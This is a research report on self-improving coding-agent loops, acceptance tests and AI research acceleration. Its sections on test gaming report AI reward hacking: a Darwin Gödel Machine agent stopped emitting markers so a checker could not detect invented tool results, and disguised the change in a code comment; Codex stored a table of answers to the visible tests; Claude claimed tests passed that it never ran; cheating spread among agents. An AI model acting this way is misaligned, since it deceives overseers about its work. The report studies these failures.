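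The pooled estimate is only a rough substitute for the definition because it averages good and bad agents together, while the definition depends on the *best* descendant. HGM partly corrects for this by testing agents that do well more often, which gives them more weight. With this weighting, the estimate's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. When every agent counted equally, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.87. The 0.51 isn't far above SICA's 0.44.

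HGM also allocates tests differently from the DGM, which gives each working child agent a fixed batch of tasks even if it fails the first nine in a row. HGM runs one task at a time and decides after each whether to test an existing agent or make a new one. Under the rule Wang and colleagues used, 800 tests are enough for about 55 agents, compared with 13 if each agent were given 60 tests.

Wang and colleagues gave HGM, the DGM and SICA the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests each. HGM's best agent passed 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the DGM's and 30 (50.0%) for SICA's. These differences are small, and SICA's run broke down before it had used half its budget. The difference in computing time is more convincing. HGM used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, against 1,231 for the DGM, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of this reduction probably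 comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search given exact CMP values could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard. The theorem gives a reason to choose CMP as the measure, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a search that can only estimate CMP.

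### Comparing several attempts at the same task

A good parent agent can still make a bad edit if it misdiagnoses why it failed. The DGM and HGM base each edit on one attempt at one task. If an agent fails because it changed the wrong file, its log may not show whether the cause was a poor search tool, a vague instruction or bad luck. If another agent solved the same task after listing every place that used the faulty function, comparing the two logs makes the missing step much easier to see.

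The archive already contains such logs, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) uses them. The system, MGM, chooses parents the same way as HGM but varies what the agent sees before an edit. Sometimes the agent sees a single failure, as before. Sometimes it sees two of its own attempts at different tasks and looks for a shared weakness. Sometimes it sees its own failure next to an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the family tree.

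An agent learns from another branch by working out what the other agent did differently and adapting that to its own program, rather than copying the code. This only works if agents from different branches have tried the same tasks, so when MGM picks the next test, it gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed. The comparisons reuse existing logs, so they need no extra tests.

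Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Each task depends on several parts of the harness, and a failure means that at least one of them is faulty. If the agent picks one suspect at random and can repair a faulty part with probability *s*, its chance of fixing a fault is

*p* = *s* × (faulty suspects / all suspects)

With five suspect parts, one fault and *s* = 0.8, the chance is 16%. If a comparison with a successful attempt rules out three of the working parts, two suspect parts remain and the chance rises to 40%. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons increase *p* in this model if the comparisons are sound. In practice, an AI model comparing two long logs may draw the wrong conclusion.

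In the experiments, HGM and MGM each had 200 tests and 24 edits. They started from the same agent, which ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone may download. On a 60-task sample of Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%, HGM reached 77.9% and MGM reached 93.2%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3%, already well above the DGM's final result. HGM raised this to 73.3% and MGM to 78.3%. MGM's lead over HGM was about nine tasks on Polyglot and three on SWE-bench.

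Liu and colleagues then removed one kind of comparison at a time and repeated the Polyglot run. MGM reached 74.6% without comparisons between branches and 79.7% without comparisons between an agent's own attempts. HGM, which uses neither, had reached 77.9%, so each kind of comparison made little difference alone, but the two together added 15 points. Perhaps each depends on the other. Cost limited how many times Liu and colleagues could repeat the experiments, so the 93.2% run may also have been lucky.

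The MGM run on Polyglot took about 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The DGM used hosted models, so Anthropic or OpenAI could have ended its run by closing an account. With an open-weight model, no provider can do that. Zhang, Wang, Liu and their colleagues have all published their systems' code, so anyone with the hardware or the money can run such a search and change its rules.

### Which gains carried over to other models and tasks

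A search that tunes a harness to one benchmark and one model might find tricks that work nowhere else. To check for this, the researchers tested finished harnesses with models or tasks that the search had not used. In each row of the table, the starting and evolved harnesses use the same model.

| System | Where the search ran | Where the harness moved | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
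| DGM | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| DGM | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| DGM | SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| DGM | Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| DGM | Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| HGM | SWE-bench Verified | Unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| MGM | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
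| MGM | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro, a harder set | 16.7% | 26.7% |

The evolved harness did better in every row, and sometimes the new model benefited more than the one used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 40 points from a harness the DGM had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This matters for control because someone who obtains only the harness can connect it to a newer model and may see an even larger gain.

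The weakest transfer was from o3-mini to Claude on Polyglot, where the score rose from 35.6% to 36.8%, only about three more tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements are general, but Claude already scored more than twice as high as o3-mini with the starting harness, so the evolved harness may mostly have made up for o3-mini's weaknesses that Claude didn't share. Transfer can also lower scores. When Liu and colleagues moved the harness that HGM had developed on Polyglot to SWE-bench Pro, the score fell from 16.7% to 13.3%.

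These tests measure how well a harness solves tasks, not whether an agent that has become better at *improving agents* can use that skill in a new field. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hyperagents*. They took agents from DGM runs that they had customised for reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and asked them to build a better grader of olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the agents had made little or no progress.

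Zhang and colleagues see the DGM's fixed step for writing edit instructions as the bottleneck. Their system puts that step inside the program that the agent can edit. Its agents developed memory and ways of tracking their own results, and when they moved to mathematics grading, they produced much better graders. The starting grader scored zero only because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of any improvement comes from fixing the format.

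On Polyglot, the new system's median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the DGM's. So making the improvement step editable had no clear benefit in coding, where the DGM already worked, though it did help in other areas. The model and the scoring stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

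## How a change is accepted or rejected, and how the test can be gamed

A self-improvement loop keeps the changes that pass its acceptance test, so it improves only what that test measures. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote shows the effect, even though people supervised the work throughout. Claude built it against a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, and it passes the whole suite. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) then ran 299 tests on the compiler, about half of them taken from that suite. It passed 83.3%. In almost all the failures, it accepted a faulty program that it should have refused, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard suite doesn't test whether a compiler refuses bad programs, so Claude could pass every test without noticing the problem.

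### What stands in for human judgement

A person improving a coding agent could read every edit and test every new version, but a loop that runs overnight uses a score or a verdict instead. Chen, Wang and Qu argue in their survey of 1,250 papers that every improvement loop is therefore a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment", and that the quality of the substitute limits how much the loop can improve the system.

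They rank the substitutes by reliability. Proof checkers come first, because a sound one never accepts a false proof. Tests and benchmarks, which run the code, come next, then models acting as judges, and last a model's own confidence in its answer. In the papers they surveyed, loops with more reliable signals tended to achieve more, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. Coding agents rarely come with proofs, so in practice their developers choose among four kinds of test:

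| Acceptance test | Cost and speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Almost free to run; seconds to minutes | Passing code that fails in ways nobody tested |
| Benchmark | Often hundreds of dollars and several hours | A lucky score, or a gain on those tasks only |
| Model as judge | A few model calls; seconds to minutes | Bias towards long answers, towards answers in a certain position and towards its own writing |
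| Human review | An engineer's time; minutes to days | Skimming large changes and missing subtle bugs |

Model judges agree with people about 80% of the time, according to the survey. A model is less reliable when it judges its own work, because it tends to be most confident about some of its mistakes and rewards them. The audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng cites a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same.

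The claim about human judgement seems right, but human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. A proof checker finds errors in long proofs far more reliably than a person does, although a person still has to decide what is worth proving. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge a related gap in their ranking, which takes the goal as given. Even with an accurate test that isn't being gamed, a loop could spend months improving something that no longer matters.

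### How noise lets useless changes in

A short test sometimes gives wrong results even if it measures the right thing. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks of some kind and proposes 100 edits to its harness. Ten would each raise its success rate to 60%, and the other 90 would make no difference. The loop tests each edit on 60 randomly chosen tasks and keeps it if the agent solves more than 30.

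A useful edit passes this test with probability 0.925. A useless edit passes with probability 0.449, since a version that solves half of all tasks will solve more than 30 out of 60 nearly half the time. If *r* is the share of useful edits among the proposals, and *a* and *b* are the two probabilities, the share of real improvements among the accepted edits is

*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*) = 0.0925 / (0.0925 + 0.404) ≈ 19%

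The loop has kept about 9 useful edits and 40 useless ones. Its log would make the results look much better, because the system solved an average of 33.4 of 60 tasks with the useless edits that passed, an apparent gain of almost six points.

Repeating the test helps a lot. If an edit has to pass several times, on 60 new tasks each time, the results are:

| Tests an edit must pass | Useful edits kept | Useless edits kept | Share that are real improvements |
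|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 40 | 19% |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 32% |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 49% |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 67% |

When an edit must pass four tests, the loop can drop it at its first failure, so the loop would run about 192 tests in total instead of 400. The Darwin Gödel Machine saves money in a similar way by giving its longer tests only to promising agents. Each test needs new tasks, because an edit that happened to suit a fixed set of 60 would keep passing.

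Real loops have similar proportions of bad proposals. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions and bank customers' messages, and for solving school mathematics problems. They also scored the rewrites on 600 items the loop never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the setting. In another experiment, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points above the true accuracy when the test had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above it when the test had 256.

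None of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried did better over a whole run than keeping whichever version scored higher. They suggest a possible reason: when an edit is accepted by luck, the current version has an inflated score on the reused items, which the next edit has to beat. The simple rule may therefore become stricter on its own.

Reusing a test also leaks information about it. If the agent sees its scores, it can fit later edits to the tasks in the test, and ordinary statistical corrections don't account for this. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE, which tells the agent only whether a change was accepted. The agent can still study detailed results on separate practice data.

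The decisions themselves reveal a little about the test, so REUSE demands more evidence as they accumulate. With *K* candidates per round and *p* acceptances before round *t*, the number of possible histories is

C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had an acceptance. With eight candidates per round and two acceptances in the first nine rounds, there are 36 × 64 = 2,304 histories. REUSE divides its allowance for error among all of them, and so guarantees that, with a probability the developer chooses, every accepted change in the run is a real improvement. The price is that it misses small gains. Four times as many test tasks roughly halve the smallest gain it can detect.

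Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on an agent that edits a program for classifying forest land, in runs of 200 rounds. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not improvements. Under REUSE, every accepted change was an improvement, but the final programs were only about as accurate as the best ones produced under the other rules. Stricter acceptance didn't produce a better system in this experiment or in Hu and Tang's. It did give Sun and colleagues a record of changes they could trust, which matters to a developer deciding whether to release the result.

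Many researchers don't run the checks that would reveal an inflated score. Of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 60% tested the final system on tasks that hadn't been used for selection, and 22% checked the results of two or more complete runs.

### A perfect score from the Darwin Gödel Machine

Noise in the scores lets useless changes pass the test by accident. An agent can also raise its score by changing what the test can detect, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is called reward hacking, which means that the score goes up without the system doing what the score was meant to measure.

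The experiment was an attempt to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from writing out imaginary tool calls and results, which it sometimes did when its input grew very long. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to remove this fault over 150 rounds, and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks. The agent's program added special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. To detect invented results, a checker looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would mean that the model was imitating a tool's output.

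One agent reached 1.67 without gaming the test, using methods such as filtering out results from tools it had not run. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. Despite instructions not to change the markers, it had stopped logging them, so the checker had nothing to find and the model could go on inventing results. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a structured log format, so someone skimming it could easily have taken it for tidying up.

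Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agent had met the measured objective without solving the problem. They connect the case to Goodhart's law, which they quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They report that agents gamed the test more often when the checker's code was visible to them, but hiding it did not prevent this case. The agent would have ranked first by score alone, and they found the problem by inspecting the edit, which the archive had preserved.

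### SpecBench and long programming tasks

SpecBench, published in May 2026, measures how often something similar happens when agents build large programs. It has 30 tasks, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Zhao and colleagues then run hidden tests that combine those features in ways the specification already requires. For a program *c*, the reward hacking gap is

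*Δ*(*c*) = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The experiments used three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, with several models and three ways of searching for better versions. Almost all combinations came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Larger programs had larger gaps. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

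The most blatant case was a C compiler that didn't compile anything. Codex had worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because it scored lower on the visible tests.

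Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped results couldn't use columns that came from joining two tables. It is debatable whether this counts as reward hacking, since an honest but weak programmer might write the same program. Weaker models also had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, as one would expect if the gap partly measures lack of skill. But for a developer who sees only the visible score, it is equally misleading whether the cause is reward hacking or lack of skill.

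Simple remedies had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points. Longer searches didn't reliably help. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, agents spent up to 100 steps making kernels faster. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure but no gain in full training runs rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Having the agent review its own history for signs of gaming reduced such cases in some settings and increased them in others.

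### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in SpecBench worked alone, but many loops let agents read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when some of that work involves cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agent sessions, most of them with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade code that treated test inputs specially. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem.

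When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, while this file was empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

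When the file listed a cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from the "accepted" label. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision.

Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. Vaid had another AI model review the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the file as working examples that other agents could read. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there, 59 went on to cheat, though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled as rejected. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would help.

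Warnings worked better when they came early. When a teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents have a way to get a decision reversed.

The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The setup was unusual, because the agents could not pass honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The findings are still relevant to systems such as the Mendel Gödel Machine, in which an agent compares its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. If that attempt had passed by cheating, the agent might conclude that the cheat was the step it had missed. This is a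 guess, because Vaid's agents did not edit their own harnesses.

### Choosing changes without a score

An agent can't fit its edits to benchmark scores if the loop doesn't use any. Ren, Rong and colleagues tried this in November 2026 with a method called ELITE, described in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*.

In each round, the agent reads its own source code, identifies seven weaknesses and proposes a fix for each. It makes each fix in a separate copy of the program. A fixed script removes copies that don't load or that contain changes to forbidden files. The model then reads the remaining edits and works out which ones complement each other, overlap, conflict, or are incomplete or needlessly complicated. It combines a compatible selection into one new version. In one round, the new version combined one copy's ability to report failed commands with another's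 ability to read very long output without getting stuck.

The new version replaces the old one if it passes a second script, which checks that the agent starts, calls its tools correctly and stops when it should. ELITE never runs a new version on a benchmark task during the search. Ren and colleagues compared the finished agents with those from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which both used scores on the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. All three methods started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures are averages of three runs, except the time and cost for the DGM and HGM, which come from their original runs.

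| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The first column favors the DGM and HGM because it shows their scores on the same 60 tasks that guided their searches. On the other two benchmarks, the DGM did slightly worse than the starting agent and the HGM gained only about a point, while ELITE gained 9 and 5 points. Each of these benchmarks had only 50 tasks, so a 9-point gain is about five tasks. However, ELITE's results were similar in all three runs. The times depend partly on how many jobs each method ran in parallel.

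These results show that an agent can improve a good deal without a benchmark score to overfit or game, at least when it starts with faults that a capable model can find by reading the code. But ELITE still has an acceptance test, and when Ren and colleagues removed its two scripts, the final agent did worse than the starting agent on all three benchmarks. The scripts check only that the program works. The model's judgement determines which edits are combined, and Chen, Wang and Qu rank such judgement below running tests. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro.

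Scores also remain useful for a developer who cares mainly about one kind of task. In a single run, Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to test all seven copies and keep the best one. This version scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, six points more than the normal method, but did worse on the other two benchmarks. And because ELITE itself doesn't measure success, the researchers had to run the benchmarks afterwards to find out whether the agent had improved.

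## When one improvement speeds up the next

A developer can use a good acceptance test to identify which improvements are real, but not to predict how much the system will improve in total. That depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before it.

Suppose the first round of a self-improvement loop adds 10 points to an agent's ability, and every later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. The total after *n* rounds is

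10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + … + 10*r*ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20. For any positive *r* below 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total levels off at 10 / (1 − *r*). If *r* is exactly 1, the shortcut on the right divides by zero, but every round adds 10 points, so the total has no ceiling. If *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

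| *r* | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 99 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | about 11,600 |

After three rounds, a loop that will level off at 100 is only six points behind one that will never level off. The noise in a 60-task benchmark could easily hide that difference. A benchmark score also can't go above 100%, so measuring *r* over many rounds requires a scale with no upper limit.

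*r* rises as the improver gets better and falls as easy improvements become scarce. In the MetaRSI comparison described earlier, the updated procedure gained about 1.5 times as much as the original. That doesn't make *r* 1.5, because both procedures started from the same system. In a real loop, the second improvement starts from an already improved system, whose remaining faults may be harder to fix.

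### Research effort and diminishing returns

Economists study a similar problem, since existing technology helps people invent new technology but also leaves fewer easy inventions to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard model of innovation to AI. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling *A* halves the computing needed to train an equally capable model. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, so by that measure *A* rose 700-fold.

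In slightly simplified notation, the model is

improvement in *A* per year = *L*ᵐ × *A*ᵏ

Here *L* is the amount of research labour, *m* is how strongly extra labour helps, and *k* is how strongly past progress helps or hinders. If *L* stays fixed and *A* becomes four times as large, the results are:

| *k* | Improvement per year | Percentage growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as large | Half as fast |
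| 1 | 4 times as large | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 8 times as large | Twice as fast |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last case self-sustaining acceleration, because progress speeds up without more researchers or chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *k* has been well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research.

The dividing line is again 1, but falling below it is less serious here than in the series. With *k* at 0.5, *A* never levels off, though each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

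AI adds a second route from past progress to new progress. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help people find better algorithms. Suppose a 1% rise in *A* makes models *b*% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up improvement by *a*%. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then

*k* + *a* × *b* > 1

A loop can meet this condition even when *k* alone is far below 1. If *k* is 0.4, the route through the models has to contribute more than 0.6.

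Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the condition. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling every year. By that estimate, progress gets harder as efficiency rises, so research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the same percentage growth. A doubling of efficiency also adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points make researchers twice as productive, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

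The estimated actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.5. This is a strong feedback loop, but it would slow down unless people and chips supplied the rest of the effort needed.

The 9% comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. The 15% is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, each unit of effort achieves less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher.

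In a July note (METR, 2026), two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, say that the least certain link is the one from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### The part that stays slow

Amdahl's law, used earlier for an engineer's week, also applies to a whole research programme. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast and the rest stays the same, the programme speeds up by a factor of

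1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3

If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast, the work as a whole speeds up only by a factor of 9.2. However fast that 90% becomes, the overall speedup stays below 10 unless AI also takes over some of the remaining 10%. If only 1% of the work stayed slow, the limit would be 100.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why a loop might accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose training has two stages, and AI can reduce the computation needed for only one of them. As it does so, the other stage comes to account for nearly all the computation, and further improvements hardly matter. Some stages also can improve only so much. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

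In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. An agent that can find only the easy improvements, the low fruit, would produce a burst of gains when first used, and a developer could mistake the burst for a permanently faster pace. But a series of better agents could keep the gains coming, and new models come out every few months.

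### What METR measured at Anthropic

These models leave open how fast progress is now. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, tried to measure this from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models. It therefore relied on scores and records.

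On METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

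When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Adding newer, unreleased models also raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Using public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump also fits the full data well if the line after it is 1.63 times as steep as the line before. That reading still includes an acceleration, but a smaller one.

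METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace had doubled, for example, an 80% share of the increase would mean that AI alone raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level.

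New training methods can also speed up progress, even when AI systems do none of the research. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Salvaggio, the shift that many users noticed from such training came in early 2025. That falls inside METR's baseline period, so this change probably doesn't explain a speed-up after October 2025, but a later improvement in training could.

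Readers can't check METR's reasoning on this point because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the redacted evidence. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

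Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the AI industry. Anthropic invited METR in, but METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). AI companies do give it free access to their models. This arrangement seems less of a problem than the redactions, which would limit what the public could check no matter who did the assessment.

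### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) sets out its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. The cause must also plausibly be AI's contribution to the research, rather than more computing or other inputs.

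In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

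METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied too heavily on a small staff survey.

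Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has also changed its position, writing in the papers for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Neither side can measure the difference between 1.97 and 2 when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The second condition can also be disputed. If AI's own contribution is 1.8, the company misses the threshold on a strict reading but meets it if AI only has to be the main cause. Anthropic wrote the threshold and also decides how much of the evidence outsiders may see.

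### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research work, Cotra argues, because capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to run three times as fast to double the total. Cotra gives a range of two to three times for this speedup.

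Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the number of chips doesn't change, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Speeding it up two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of about 10, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

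Kwa (2026) started from the eightfold rise in merged code. If each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though not eight times. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the assumptions, and the earlier discussion of line counts showed why it is doubtful that each line is as useful as before.

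If Anthropic's pace doubled and then held steady, that would be a large change, but the pace would have to keep rising to show that each improvement was speeding up the next. Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which the speed-up compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. At the 9% per point that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the speed-up would not sustain itself. METR's public data cover only about a year of the faster period, which is too short to tell whether the speed-up is compounding, especially if part of the rise was a single jump.

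### Choosing what to try next

If agents can write the code and run the experiments, the slow part of research is deciding which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested how well a model makes such decisions, using 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour that didn't help. It showed the model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

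Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons (about 66), and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% (about 83) in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude generally chooses better than a researcher. The rise between models is better evidence of improvement, since all of them were tested on the same moments. However, a Claude judge may favour the way newer Claude models write.

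Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

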